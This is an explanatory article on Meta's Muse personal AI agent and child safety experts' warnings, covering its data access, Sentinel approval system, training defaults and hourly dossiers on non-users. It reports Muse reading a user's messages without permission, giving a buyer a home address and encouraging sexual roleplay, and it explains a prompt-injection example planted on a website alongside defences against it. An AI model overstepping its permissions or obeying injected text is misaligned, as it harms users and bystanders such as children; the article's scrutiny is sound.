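# Meta's Muse AI assistant and the warnings from child safety experts

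## What is Muse, and how did it become a child safety question?

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. With a user's permission, it reads their messages, email and calendar and does tasks for them, such as answering email, booking travel or buying what they need. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over. On 13 November the technology news site TechRadar reported, in *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, that AI experts and campaigners for children's digital safety saw severe risks in Muse for children and teenagers, although Meta's rules don't allow anyone under 18 to have an account.

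### From answering to acting

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through software as well as answering questions. Suppose a colleague emails to ask whether Tuesday's meeting can move to Thursday. A chatbot can write a polite reply if the user pastes the message in, but the user still has to check the calendar, send the reply and move the meeting. An agent with access to the inbox and calendar could find the message and do all of this itself. ABC News made the same distinction on launch day in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), explaining that a chatbot helps with the wording of an email, while an agent can, at least in theory, receive the message, work out an answer and send it.

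Chatbots and agents both run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to produce more of it. In a chatbot, the model's text appears on the screen and the person decides what to do with it. In an agent, another program treats some of that text as commands. For example, the model writes an instruction to search the inbox for a certain name, the program runs the search and returns the results to the model as text, and the model writes the next instruction. This repeats until the task is done or reaches a step that needs the user's approval. Because nobody specifies the steps beforehand, an agent can take on a request as loose as getting a better price for a used car, but it is also hard to predict which steps it will take in someone's accounts.

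Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they invent a statement and present it as fact. In the meeting example, the false statement might be that Thursday is free when the calendar shows a dentist's appointment. A chatbot's user can notice the mistake before sending the reply, but an agent acting on its own may already have sent it and arranged the rest of the week around it. Meta has Muse stop for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, which should catch some of these errors. The check is less useful against a false note that Muse stores for later, because storing a note doesn't send anything.

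How an agent behaves, what it records and what tone it takes depend partly on internal instructions the company gives the model. These instructions stay in place as the user types requests, and the user does not ordinarily see them.

Each user's Muse runs on what Meta calls Muse Secure VM. A VM, or virtual machine, is a computer emulated in software, and the hardware in Meta's data centres runs many of them at once. Muse's VM has its own browser and files, and it keeps running after the user closes the app. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta describes it as a dedicated computer that no one else's agent can reach, with a separate program, Sentinel, that must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet.

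To the person using it, Muse is simply a text thread in either the Muse app or WhatsApp. Users can name their agent, make an avatar for it and adjust how it communicates, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta offers a free tier, which it expects to be enough for most people, and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Muse runs on a model called Muse Spark, which is unrelated to Google's agent Gemini Spark.

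Muse also makes suggestions without being prompted. In Meta's example, Muse helps the user plan a dinner party. It turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu, and accounts for the friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. The user may have mentioned those restrictions only once. This is helpful, but it depends on Muse keeping a record of people who never signed up for it.

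Muse's mascot is Jolly, a fuzzy, smiling plush creature. Meta's artwork for the European launch, which GeekRadar reproduced in *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026), shows Jolly in an airport beside luggage with European flag stickers. An advertiser selling office software to professionals would probably have chosen a different image.

### Why Meta built it

Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, made the case for such a product about four weeks before the launch, in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which the Associated Press dates to Monday 10 August (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). He promised that "everyone will have an exceptionally capable personal agent" that understands its owner's goals and works around the clock on relationships, health, career, finances and running the home. Free versions would be available to billions of people.

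The essay bases this on an argument about power. Zuckerberg believes that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, is a few years away and that the main question is who will direct it. He argues that no single system could be benevolent to everybody at once, because people's values conflict. He proposes giving each person an agent and letting people check one another, as they do in markets and democracies. In court, for example, he says one litigant with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage, but if everyone had such a lawyer, justice would be fairer than it is now. He says most other AI laboratories build for companies and governments, so the balance of power will favour individuals only if Meta's approach leads.

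Several steps in this argument are open to doubt, and ABC News noted that critics had derided the essay as fantastical. The weak point for child safety is that the lawyer example depends on everybody in the courtroom having their own agent, and Muse's rules don't allow anyone under 18 to have one. A child in a Muse household lives around an agent that acts for someone else, and the essay's checks and balances don't protect that child.

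Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described Muse to Axios as an early but big step toward this "personal superintelligence". Muse carries no advertising. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian technology site's report on the same October earnings call, Meta expects Muse eventually to bring in more revenue per user than Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger do today, a figure that Zuckerberg put at a few hundred dollars a year. Meta is building the computing capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. These plans give Meta good reason to make Muse likeable and to want people to use it daily at home.

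### From the launch to the warning

On 8 September, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called Muse safe, secure and private. The National (2026) noted that critics had found Meta's earlier products lacking in these qualities. Only people in the United States could sign up at first. Later that month, Canada became the first other country where Muse was available.

On 23 September, at Meta's Connect event in Menlo Park, Zuckerberg showed the Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device for talking to Muse away from a phone. The Week's *Muse* (2026), which includes a photograph of him showing the device, called the agent itself a "genuinely impressive" digital helper. Coverage was less favorable in early October, when journalists reported on Muse's memory and how much it writes down about the people in a user's life.

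Meta kept expanding Muse's availability through the autumn. By 13 November, when TechRadar published its article, Muse had reached Japan and Singapore, with India to follow. The product was officially described as a productivity assistant for adults, but TechRadar thought it looked like a customizable toy. The article compared the Charm to a Tamagotchi, the egg-shaped electronic pet that children carried on their keychains in the 1990s. The experts objected to combining a cuddly design with microphones around children. Meta had not yet confirmed a release date for the Charm, so part of the warning concerned a device that was not yet on sale.

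Reuters published an investigation of Muse on 18 November, but the warnings that month did not slow Muse's expansion. Meta launched Muse in Britain in November, announced on 3 December that it would sell the Charm in the United States, and announced the EU launch on 7 December in a newsroom post, *Meet Muse* (Meta, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*, puts the EU launch two weeks after the British one and confirms that the EU service is also for people aged 18 and over. On the day of the EU launch, Muse was in app stores in Germany and Romania, among other countries, but Meta had not confirmed which European countries it fully supported, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse in the EU*, noted continuing concern about privacy and the agent's access to user data.

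### How many people use it

The published usage figures measure different things. The earliest come from Meta's internal data. The Information reported in *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* that more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week, of whom more than 3 million gave it at least one prompt. By 1 October, Muse also had more than 5 million downloads. Hutchinson (2026), citing data from the market research firm Sensor Tower, reported in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* that only 23 apps had ever achieved such uptake.

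Downloads then doubled in under three weeks. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse passed 10 million downloads in the United States within 40 days of launch, which only 11 other apps had done. *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that 39% of Meta's advertising spending went to Muse in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September. Only 30% of new users were still using the app a week after installing it.

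On 21 October Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The headline on Osmonbekov's report gives 10 million as the number of people who "used" Muse, but setting up an account does not establish use. According to Сизов, Zuckerberg also said that about 25% of the people who had created a Muse now used it every day. If that share applies to all 10 million, Muse had about 2.5 million daily users, compared with 3.64 billion for Meta's older apps together. Muse had grown quickly by October but was still small, and it had yet to launch in Britain and the EU.

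These numbers don't show how many users are under 18. They are counts of installations, accounts and prompts, and the account holder is by definition an adult, whoever is typing. They also leave out people Muse has information about only through a user, such as dinner guests with allergies and children whose school emails a parent.

### A product for adults

Muse alarmed people who work on children's safety even though it is an assistant for adults. Meta could fairly reply that age limits exist to address this concern. Many things in a family home are for adults only, and a bank's app does not become a child safety question because the customer has children.

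Meta's own examples partly explain why Muse became a child safety question. In the August essay, one of Zuckerberg's first examples of what a personal agent is good for was baking with a daughter: the agent plans recipes for the two of them each weekend, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions while they bake. The launch artwork, which Constantin (2026) used in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, includes a sample message in which Muse points out that Halloween is coming and offers to order costumes. These uses are ordinary and rather charming, but they involve a child who is in the room or is the subject of the errand, and the agent does the job better the more it has on file about that child. An age limit on accounts doesn't control which children are within range of a microphone or named in a parent's inbox.

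In August 2026, the month before Muse appeared, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health, and promised to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. Campaigners who had spent years on that dispute then saw Meta put a smiling plush creature on a product it described as unsuitable for anyone under 18. They had reason to ask whether the age limit would keep minors out and, if so, what it would protect.

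## What did the child safety experts object to, and how did Meta answer?

The campaigners object to more than the age limit. Chiara Castro's article for TechRadar covers spying as much as childhood. It ran in the site's privacy and security section under the line "It looks like a toy, but experts say it acts like a spy". Castro is concerned that a "cuddly, disarming design" comes with "always-on microphones and ambient recording".

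Anyone can read the age rule or look at the mascot. The microphones are harder to judge because Muse is a phone app that someone opens to dictate a request, while the Charm, then unreleased, is a separate keychain device with an always-on microphone. The severe risks the experts described are a prediction about what will happen once these products are in family homes.

Another critic, The White Hatter, a Canadian organisation that runs digital safety programmes for schools, parents and police, responded to the Charm the day after Zuckerberg showed it. *Meta’s New AI “Muse Charm”* (2026) considers what changes when AI stops being something teenagers open on a phone and becomes something "they carry everywhere". It raises questions about privacy, emotional attachment and developmental readiness, meaning whether a child is mature enough for such a companion. A follow-up a day later, *Beyond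 the Smartphone* (2026), discusses the Charm alongside AI glasses and OpenAI's work with the former Apple design chief Jony Ive. It suggests that parents may soon have to decide when a child should have their own AI, which seems to assume that children's versions will come, whatever Meta's rule is now.

The best-known child safety organisations appear not to have published a statement on Muse itself by early December. They include the American groups Fairplay and Common Sense Media and the British charities 5Rights and the NSPCC. Fairplay and Common Sense Media have written a lot about AI toys and Meta's other chatbots, and much of the case against Muse draws on that work. It may not fully apply to Muse, which is closed to all minors, because AI toys are sold for children and Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, accepts users from the age of 13.

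### Children will use it anyway

A child can use Muse by entering a false birth date or by using a parent's phone, and a rule about accounts doesn't prevent the second. The objection holds if either method is easy and a fair number of children want to use it.

Some evidence suggests that they would want to. The education blogger Pedro (2026), in *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens*, relays a Common Sense Media finding that 67% of American children aged 9 to 17 have used an AI chatbot, with 40% naming ChatGPT among the tools. ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13, so some of these children may have been too young for what they used, but a single figure for the whole age range doesn't show how many. It also includes teenagers who used chatbots that allow them, and a 15-year-old with a permitted ChatGPT account has not got past any age barrier.

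Age terms set for a piece of software may also not carry over to a product someone builds around it. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a plush bunny that ran on ChatGPT and was listed for ages three and up. When the British group Alliance 4 Children tested the bunny, the toy suggested that a child could consent to "being touched for pleasure". Amazon removed the listing. According to the group, the toy was back 48 hours later under a different retailer, and Amazon then removed that listing too. Meta has more control than ChatGPT's maker had over the bunny, because it makes both Muse and the Charm and could require an adult's account for the device to work. It still could not control whom the adult gives the keychain to.

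How much this matters depends partly on what a child would find. The day before Castro's article appeared, *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026) reported that an adult tester, Vanniall, wanted to see whether Muse would stop a boundary-pushing scenario, and Muse encouraged it. The test doesn't show how many children get in, but it makes each child's access more concerning.

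### It will record them

A device's microphone can pick up a child who never touches the device. Whether that counts as recording depends on what happens to the sound. Many voice devices that people call "always on" listen continuously for a wake word and discard everything else. The serious form of the experts' claim is true only if the Charm or the app captures speech not addressed to it, sends or keeps that speech or text made from it, and can't reliably leave out a child's voice.

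In *Don't Believe His Lies*, the technology journalist Dellinger (2026) made much the same charge in September, describing the Charm as an always-on AI that listens for its owner's voice while "collecting who knows what else". Outsiders knew little at the time about what it collected. Dellinger worries more that people who carry a charming gadget that listens all day will stop noticing that it listens, as Dellinger thinks many have done with the cameras in Meta's smart glasses. The manufacturer has sold more than nine million pairs of the glasses.

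Those glasses are one reason critics don't give the Charm the benefit of the doubt. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reports that two Democratic senators opened an investigation into allegations that the glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without their consent, and that Meta trains AI models on the data. These allegations concern a different product, one with a camera, and don't establish what the Charm's microphone does. But bystanders have the same problem with both devices, because someone else agreed to the terms.

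### It will profile them through adults

In this case, the child may never use Muse. For example, a parent connects an email account, and Muse reads the school's messages about a reading assessment or a fight in the playground. The objection holds only if Muse keeps what it learns about people other than its user, links it to a particular child, and does both without anyone having decided that it should.

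Technology journalists raised this concern before the child safety campaigners did, and about non-users in general. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, warned of privacy risks for anyone on the periphery of a user's life. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, pointed out that 3.9 billion people use Meta's products and could add to what the agent remembers about their friends, family and contacts. That number is an upper limit and is little help in estimating how many people Muse has notes on. The concern readily extends to children, because few non-users appear in an adult's messages as often as the adult's own children.

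The parent's email provider already holds the same messages, but they are scattered over years among receipts and newsletters. An agent that gathers them into a description of one child creates something new, and can make mistakes in it. The parent's permission is supposed to govern what the agent reads, but critics can point to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. That article concerns an adult's texts, but a child's messages to that adult would be in the same place.

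This objection depends less than the others on the mascot or the microphone. It would still apply if Muse had a plain design and no child used the app.

### They will grow attached to it

The White Hatter explicitly raises attachment as a concern, and Jolly's toy-like look matters most here. The argument depends on children spending repeated time with Jolly, its design inviting affection, and that affection harming them, for instance by taking the place of friends or making them tell the device things they would otherwise keep private.

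Observers outside child safety also find the design childish. In *Meta’s new AI avatar feels like a distraction from the bigger picture*, published on a design site, Fear (2026) complained of feeling infantilised by it. Dellinger calls the Charm "kid-friendly in its design" and likens Jolly to a Labubu, a grinning furry doll. But many adults collect Labubus, and Dellinger expects many to take up the Charm. Alexandr Wang also spent days in September posting Jolly memes, some of them sexually suggestive, which would be an unlikely way to market to young children. A cute mascot is weak evidence that Meta is targeting children, but the attachment argument requires only that children like what they see.

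Dellinger also explains why the Charm might reach people whom the app doesn't. An agent is mainly useful for buying things and managing appointments, so it appeals only to people with money and full calendars, while a digital pet appeals to anyone. Dellinger calls it a "Trojan horse" for that reason. The column is about the general public, but the argument applies most clearly to children, who don't need a booking agent but would enjoy a pet.

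The evidence that such designs produce attachment comes from other products. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rates AI toys an "Unacceptable" risk. Its testers tried three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, on accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and Common Sense Media concluded that the toys create emotional attachment through deliberate design features. Test accounts can show how a toy responds to a user registered as six years old, but they can't measure what a six-year-old comes to feel. Before Christmas 2025, Fairplay issued an advisory arguing that AI toys prey on children's trust and disrupt human relationships. According to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), more than 150 experts and groups endorsed it, including MIT professor Sherry Turkle and paediatrician Jenny Radesky.

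The closest evidence about Muse itself comes from *Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried* (Chow, 2026), which found older Americans using it for companionship as well as everyday tasks. So an agent built for errands can become company for some users, even without a keychain. That children would respond the same way, or more strongly, is still a prediction.

### Meta has not earned trust

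This objection is about Meta itself, and it gives parents a reason to discount the company's assurances on all the other points. It is persuasive if Meta's past conduct is a good guide to how it will run Muse, and if outsiders can't check the safeguards for themselves.

The bluntest criticism came from Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director. In Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See What Topics Their Teens Ask* (2026), issued in April, he accused Meta of using its chatbots mainly to manipulate teenagers into staying online longer, through "unhealthy emotional connections to bots". His claim about Meta's motive needs adjusting for Muse, which carries no advertising. An hour of idle chat with Jolly is therefore worth less to Meta than an hour on Instagram, but the company still profits if people grow fond enough of Muse to keep using it.

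Fairplay has stronger evidence for its criticism of Meta's safety tools. It says that its report *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* found two-thirds of the safety tools for Instagram's teenage accounts ineffective or nonexistent. When Meta promised to alert supervising parents if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of self-harm, Fairplay called this a step in the right direction but advised scepticism about whether the alerts would work. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reports that nearly every state attorney general also pressed Congress for stronger protection of minors online. They did so two months after the multistate settlement with Meta, which Law360 values at $17 billion.

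After testing Meta AI, Common Sense Media (2025) recommended that nobody under 18 use it. Meta adopted that limit for Muse from the first day, a point in its favour that critics rarely mention. Critics who doubt that the limit will hold are making a different complaint from the one they made about Meta AI, which allowed 13-year-olds to use it by design.

### What Meta has said

Meta is not known to have replied directly to Castro's article or to The White Hatter. Its position can only be inferred from its general statements about Muse, chiefly that Muse is for adults and that it is a "secure, private" agent. The quoted words come from the launch post, which Meta wrote two months before the experts' warning.

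Meta's age rule addresses the fear that children will use Muse, and does so well if Meta enforces it. It doesn't address the risk to children who are nearby when an adult uses Muse, or who are mentioned in an adult's email. Meta's promise of security is mostly about strangers, since it means other people's agents can't reach the computer where a user's Muse keeps its files. Campaigners who object to profiling don't want a file on the child to exist at all, even if it never leaks.

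Meta does give parents some oversight of its other assistant, Meta AI. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents can see which topics their children have asked about, but not the conversations. Golin had already attacked this approach in April for putting the burden on parents instead of making the product safe. The tool would also be an awkward fit for Muse, which officially has no child users to supervise. Meta could reasonably say that building parental controls into Muse would look like an invitation to teenagers. Without them, though, a child who borrows a parent's Muse has fewer safeguards than one who uses Meta AI openly.

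In the fortnight after Castro's article, campaigners increased the pressure on AI toys. More than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling them over Christmas, insisting in a letter quoted by Bot Mutiny that products "should be shown to be safe before they reach children". In Britain, 52 MPs and peers called for AI chatbot toys to be withdrawn from sale until makers prove them safe, after one toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony (Mortimer, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, 2026). Both campaigns concern toys, and Meta doesn't class Muse or the Charm as a toy. If it did, campaigners would expect it to prove the Charm safe for children before selling it. Because Meta calls Muse a product for adults, it has so far left its critics to provide any evidence about children.

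## What can Muse see and do, and what limits has Meta set?

Muse starts with what the user types and, as Social Media Today reported at launch, a link to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles for context. Nearly all its other information comes from access the user adds later, and most of the safeguards Meta describes concern that access. How well those safeguards protect a child therefore depends largely on what a parent decides to connect.

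### How information reaches Muse

Chatting with Muse requires no approval. A father who asks it to help him answer a worried message from his son's teacher tells it about his son, regardless of his settings.

A Connector, Meta's tool for linking an outside account, gives Muse access to far more. Before the launch, Android Authority expected Connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and health apps such as Peloton and HealthEx. *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, the fullest technical account, by Meta vice president Sheasha (2026), adds cars, home systems, Instagram and Facebook. With email, the user decides whether Muse can only read messages or also send them. Axios reported that users can also limit permissions to a single task, transaction or period of time. A parent could in principle let Muse see the family calendar for one booking and then end its access. But Muse can't make unprompted suggestions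 about a calendar it no longer sees, so people who like the suggestions will probably leave the access on.

Read-only access stops Muse from writing to the school, but it doesn't reduce how much Muse learns about the child. Muse can still see the reading assessment and the note about the playground fight in the inbox.

Meta worked with each outside company on the Connectors it supplies. Muse can also write its own Connectors for any service that has an API, a channel through which programs exchange data. So there is no fixed list of services that Muse can reach.

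Muse also has a browser, which the user can watch as it works. If a site needs a password, the user can type it in, and Meta says Muse can then use the password without seeing it. But Muse still has to read the pages it opens after the user signs in. If a parent signs in to a school's website so that Muse can pay for a trip, Muse can also see anything else on those pages, even if the school has no agreement with Meta.

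Phone and computer apps can also request access through the operating system. On Android, an app with notification access can read other apps' alerts, which often include the first lines of a message. On a Mac, screen recording lets an app capture what other programs display, and accessibility access lets it read and operate their windows. The user approves each permission in the system settings, and the approval isn't limited to one contact or conversation. Meta doesn't mention any of the three in its launch post. If a user granted one to Muse, it could receive a child's texts without a Connector to the messaging app.

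A technology columnist reported that Muse read his messages in the Messages app without explicit permission, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users — but not in a good way*, published on 30 September. The foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, objects that Muse needs broad permissions and still may not do what the user wants.

### Booking a dentist

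Suppose a mother tells Muse to book a check-up for her daughter Ella after school next week. Meta's descriptions make it fairly clear what would happen next.

The app sends her message over a secure connection directly to her own virtual machine. The program that runs the agent combines the message with Muse's internal instructions and any stored notes it needs, then passes the text to the language model. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), from a Japanese technology site, describes observations of a fairly modest computer, with two virtual processors and about 8 GB of memory, and explains that the model and sometimes the browser can run elsewhere. Sheasha confirms that the machine sends out "limited data" for the model to process, along with telemetry, which usually means technical data about how a system is running. Meta's "dedicated computer" stores the family's files,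 but Ella's name may leave it when the program passes her message to the model.

Separate models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check the main model's inputs and outputs for dangerous uses and for prompt injection, which is text hidden in a web page, email or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. The main model then replies with a command to check the calendar.

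That command runs inside a sealed-off part of the virtual machine. Meta stores the calendar login and the safety programs outside it because Muse constantly handles material written by strangers. Even a hostile program that gained full control of the sealed-off part would not automatically control the rest. The calendar request goes through Sentinel, which confirms that the mother has allowed Muse to read her calendar and lets the request through, and the calendar shows that Wednesday at four is free.

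Muse now opens the dental practice's website and reads text written by a stranger. If someone had hidden an instruction on the page to copy the user's recent emails into the booking form, the model might follow it. Sheasha writes that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. The emails would still have to get past Sentinel, which Muse can't override.

The booking form asks for Ella's full name, date of birth and allergies. Sentinel can allow Muse to submit it, block it or ask the mother. Meta's rule about emails and purchases doesn't clearly cover a form with a child's medical details, though most parents would presumably want to be asked. David Singleton, a Meta vice president of engineering, has said that Sentinel's questions go directly to the user without passing through the model. This prevents a model that has been tricked from rewording a question to make it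 look harmless. If the practice wants a deposit, Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. According to SiliconANGLE, Link issues a single-use card number, which keeps the real card details from Muse.

Once the mother approves, the practice has Ella's details, and Meta's controls don't cover that copy. If Muse has permission to change the calendar, it adds the appointment. It also records what it did in an audit trail that the mother can read. It may save a note of the allergy for next time, perhaps on a person page, one of the files it builds about people in a user's life.

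The dentist would have learned all this from a paper form too, but Ella's date of birth and allergies have also passed through Meta's systems, and some of that information may stay there.

### Where the approvals fall short

Sentinel checks for permission, but if the mother has two daughters and Muse books for the wrong one, Sentinel has no obvious way of knowing. The user has to catch that mistake, and Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios that constant requests for approval would lead people to grant them by reflex. Muse therefore asks about more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. This seems a sensible compromise, but it means Meta decides which actions are sensitive enough to show a parent beforehand.

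The Freedom of the Press Foundation also cites a man who said he had asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He said it agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. He had wanted Muse to deal with buyers, and arranging a collection normally involves sharing an address, but this also reveals where any children in the house live. This is one user's account, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

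Writing for Meta, Sheasha makes more modest claims than the company's advertising. He says Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but expects the safety systems to make them rarer and less damaging. He admits that when Meta's staff first gave the agent access to their inboxes and calendars, it "didn't always work out as planned". Meta tested the system with simulated attacks and a private bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and opened the bounty to everyone on launch day. The maximum reward is $300,000 per report, or $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

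Those sums are large enough to give skilled people a reason to look for security holes. In the keyboard case, though, nobody had to break in. Muse apparently gave away the address while doing its assigned job, and a bounty for attacks does little about that. Approving Muse's plan beforehand doesn't guarantee that it will carry the plan out correctly, either. In the Android Authority column *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, Grush (2026) imagines a user who approves a plan that looks fine at a glance and later finds that Muse misread a source and the faulty report has already gone to management.

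Users can also disconnect a service or tell Muse to forget something. These controls are useful to the account holder, but a 14-year-old whose mother has linked her own email to Muse has neither, and may not know that Muse exists.

### What Meta itself can see

The virtual machine that keeps strangers out runs on Meta's hardware. Singleton has said company policy bars Meta from accessing users' Muse data, although access would be technically possible. A parent who connects an inbox today therefore relies on Meta to follow that policy.

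In September Meta promised stronger protection with Muse Confidential VM, due "later this year", which would encrypt the whole machine under a key that only the user holds. The plan relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware that keeps data encrypted even from the company operating the computer. In such a system, the hardware usually produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The user's app can compare this fingerprint with a published one before sending any secrets, to detect whether someone has replaced the software with a version that spies on the user.

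Meta plans to publish the finished program files and a public log of versions, and to let selected security firms inspect the source code. It has also worked on the design with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal. Both are good signs, and the planned releases and inspections could let outsiders check much of the promise. Confidential VM appears not to have been released by early December.

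Meta's previous attempt at this kind of protection shows some of the difficulty. WhatsApp's Private Inference feature uses similar hardware so that AI can, for example, summarise encrypted messages without Meta reading them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the feature before release, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, all of which Meta has since patched. The auditors warn that any input the fingerprint leaves out can become a weakness. Meta deserves some credit for commissioning the audit and fixing the problems, but Muse will be harder to protect because it has to deal with outside websites and accounts as well as text.

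Even if encryption works perfectly, it will only stop Meta from reading what Muse has stored about a child. Muse and the parent will still have the information. Encryption may also make it harder for Meta to notice from a conversation that the person typing is 12.

### Training, advertising and a human on the phone

Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models unless they change a default setting. The Freedom of the Press Foundation mentions this default in its warning about Muse. Many people never change default settings, and this one favours Meta. Axios considered Muse's privacy options better than those of Meta's earlier AI products.

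Meta's launch post doesn't explain what an "interaction" includes. It could mean only the messages a user types, or it could also include the emails and web pages that Muse reads while carrying out a request. The model receives both as text. Which meaning Meta applies matters a great deal for a child who appears in a parent's inbox. The safest course for a parent is to opt out before connecting anything. Muse will still send text to the model after a parent opts out, because it can't work otherwise.

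Meta makes a firmer promise about advertising, saying that Muse doesn't share conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with Meta's ad systems. If Meta keeps to this, a parent's question about a child's eczema shouldn't lead to ads for skin cream on Instagram. But the promise covers only what Muse passes on. Many online shops tell Meta about their sales to measure their advertising, and a shop could also report a purchase made by Muse.

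The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, is suspicious of Muse. *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, written by EPIC's senior counsel Calli Schroeder and published on 2 October, reports that many people wonder whether Muse is another Meta ploy to gather personal data. Meta can answer that users choose what to connect and that its ad systems don't receive that data. This is a fair reply to the charge that Muse exists to feed Meta's advertising. It doesn't really address the complaint about how much data Meta collects, because Muse becomes more useful as people connect more of their lives to it, and Meta encourages them to do so.

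For a short time, some of this information may also have reached human contractors. Meta had been testing a feature that let Muse make phone calls, but businesses didn't always cooperate. One tester said an insurance company kept hanging up when the AI disclosed that it wasn't human. Meta then tried a "human concierge" on its own employees, in which a person made the call. Pearl (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*, relays a Reuters report based on internal conversations at Meta. Employees could apparently opt out, but some worried that the feature would pass sensitive information to the person making the call. One complained that a contractor had made a racist reference.

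A Meta vice president apologised, called the way the company had run the test "a miss" and said it had rolled back the calling feature. The executive also said that human involvement could raise the success rate of calls into the high 90s, well above what the AI managed alone, so Meta has a practical reason to try again. Meta told Pearl that it would release the feature only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures".

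The known test involved Meta's staff, and there is no evidence that a contractor handled a call about the child of a member of the public. But a dentist's receptionist might well hang up on a machine, so if the concierge came back, Ella's mother would need to know that a stranger, rather than the AI, might read out her daughter's date of birth.

### Who answers for Muse's mistakes

Schroeder also objects to the word "agent", because it may suggest that the software has a duty to act in its user's best interest. A lawyer or an estate agent generally owes clients that duty, but Muse doesn't. Alexandr Wang told Axios at launch that Meta was exploring commerce as a further source of revenue. If that money came from sellers, Meta would have a conflict of interest, which a human buyer's agent would normally have to disclose to the client. Meta's safeguards are valuable because they give users a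 say over what Muse does, but they don't guarantee that it will put users first.

Meta is responsible for more of Muse's errors in Britain than in the United States, according to a comparison of its terms of service published by Politico in *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more liability* (Bambridge, 2026). Purchases through Link have some protection, including cover for lost or damaged goods and free returns on eligible items, but this wouldn't help if Muse sent an address to the wrong person.

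The British terms are better at least partly because a regulator got involved before the launch. Meta revised them in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The CMA didn't disclose which clauses changed. Meta also made a voluntary monitoring commitment with the data protection regulator. On launch day, 24 November, the CMA (2026) said the usual consumer rules apply to AI agents, so Meta must give people clear information and fair terms.

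These terms are an agreement between Meta and an adult who has chosen to use Muse. Ella hasn't agreed to anything, and her mother's right to complain about a botched booking doesn't give Ella any say over what Muse stores about her.

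## What does Muse record about people, including children who never use it?

Muse keeps written pages on its user and the people around that user, and updates these pages every hour. WIRED and TIME reported this in early October 2026 after studying Muse's internal instructions. WIRED published first, and Hutchinson (2026) discussed its report on 4 October in *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data*. TIME followed two days later.

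The instructions are good evidence of what Meta wants Muse to write down, but weaker evidence of what is in anybody's files, because language models don't follow every instruction and Muse can only record information it receives. A user who has connected nothing to Muse and asks only for recipes will presumably have little in their files.

### Hourly pages and nightly reviews

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that the hourly updates cover the user and anyone the user has mentioned in chats, messages and emails that Muse has read, including people who don't use Muse. Other people's pages record how they met the user, what interests the two share and what they have argued about. The instructions also call for notes on "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group, so a page might describe how two of the user's friends get on.

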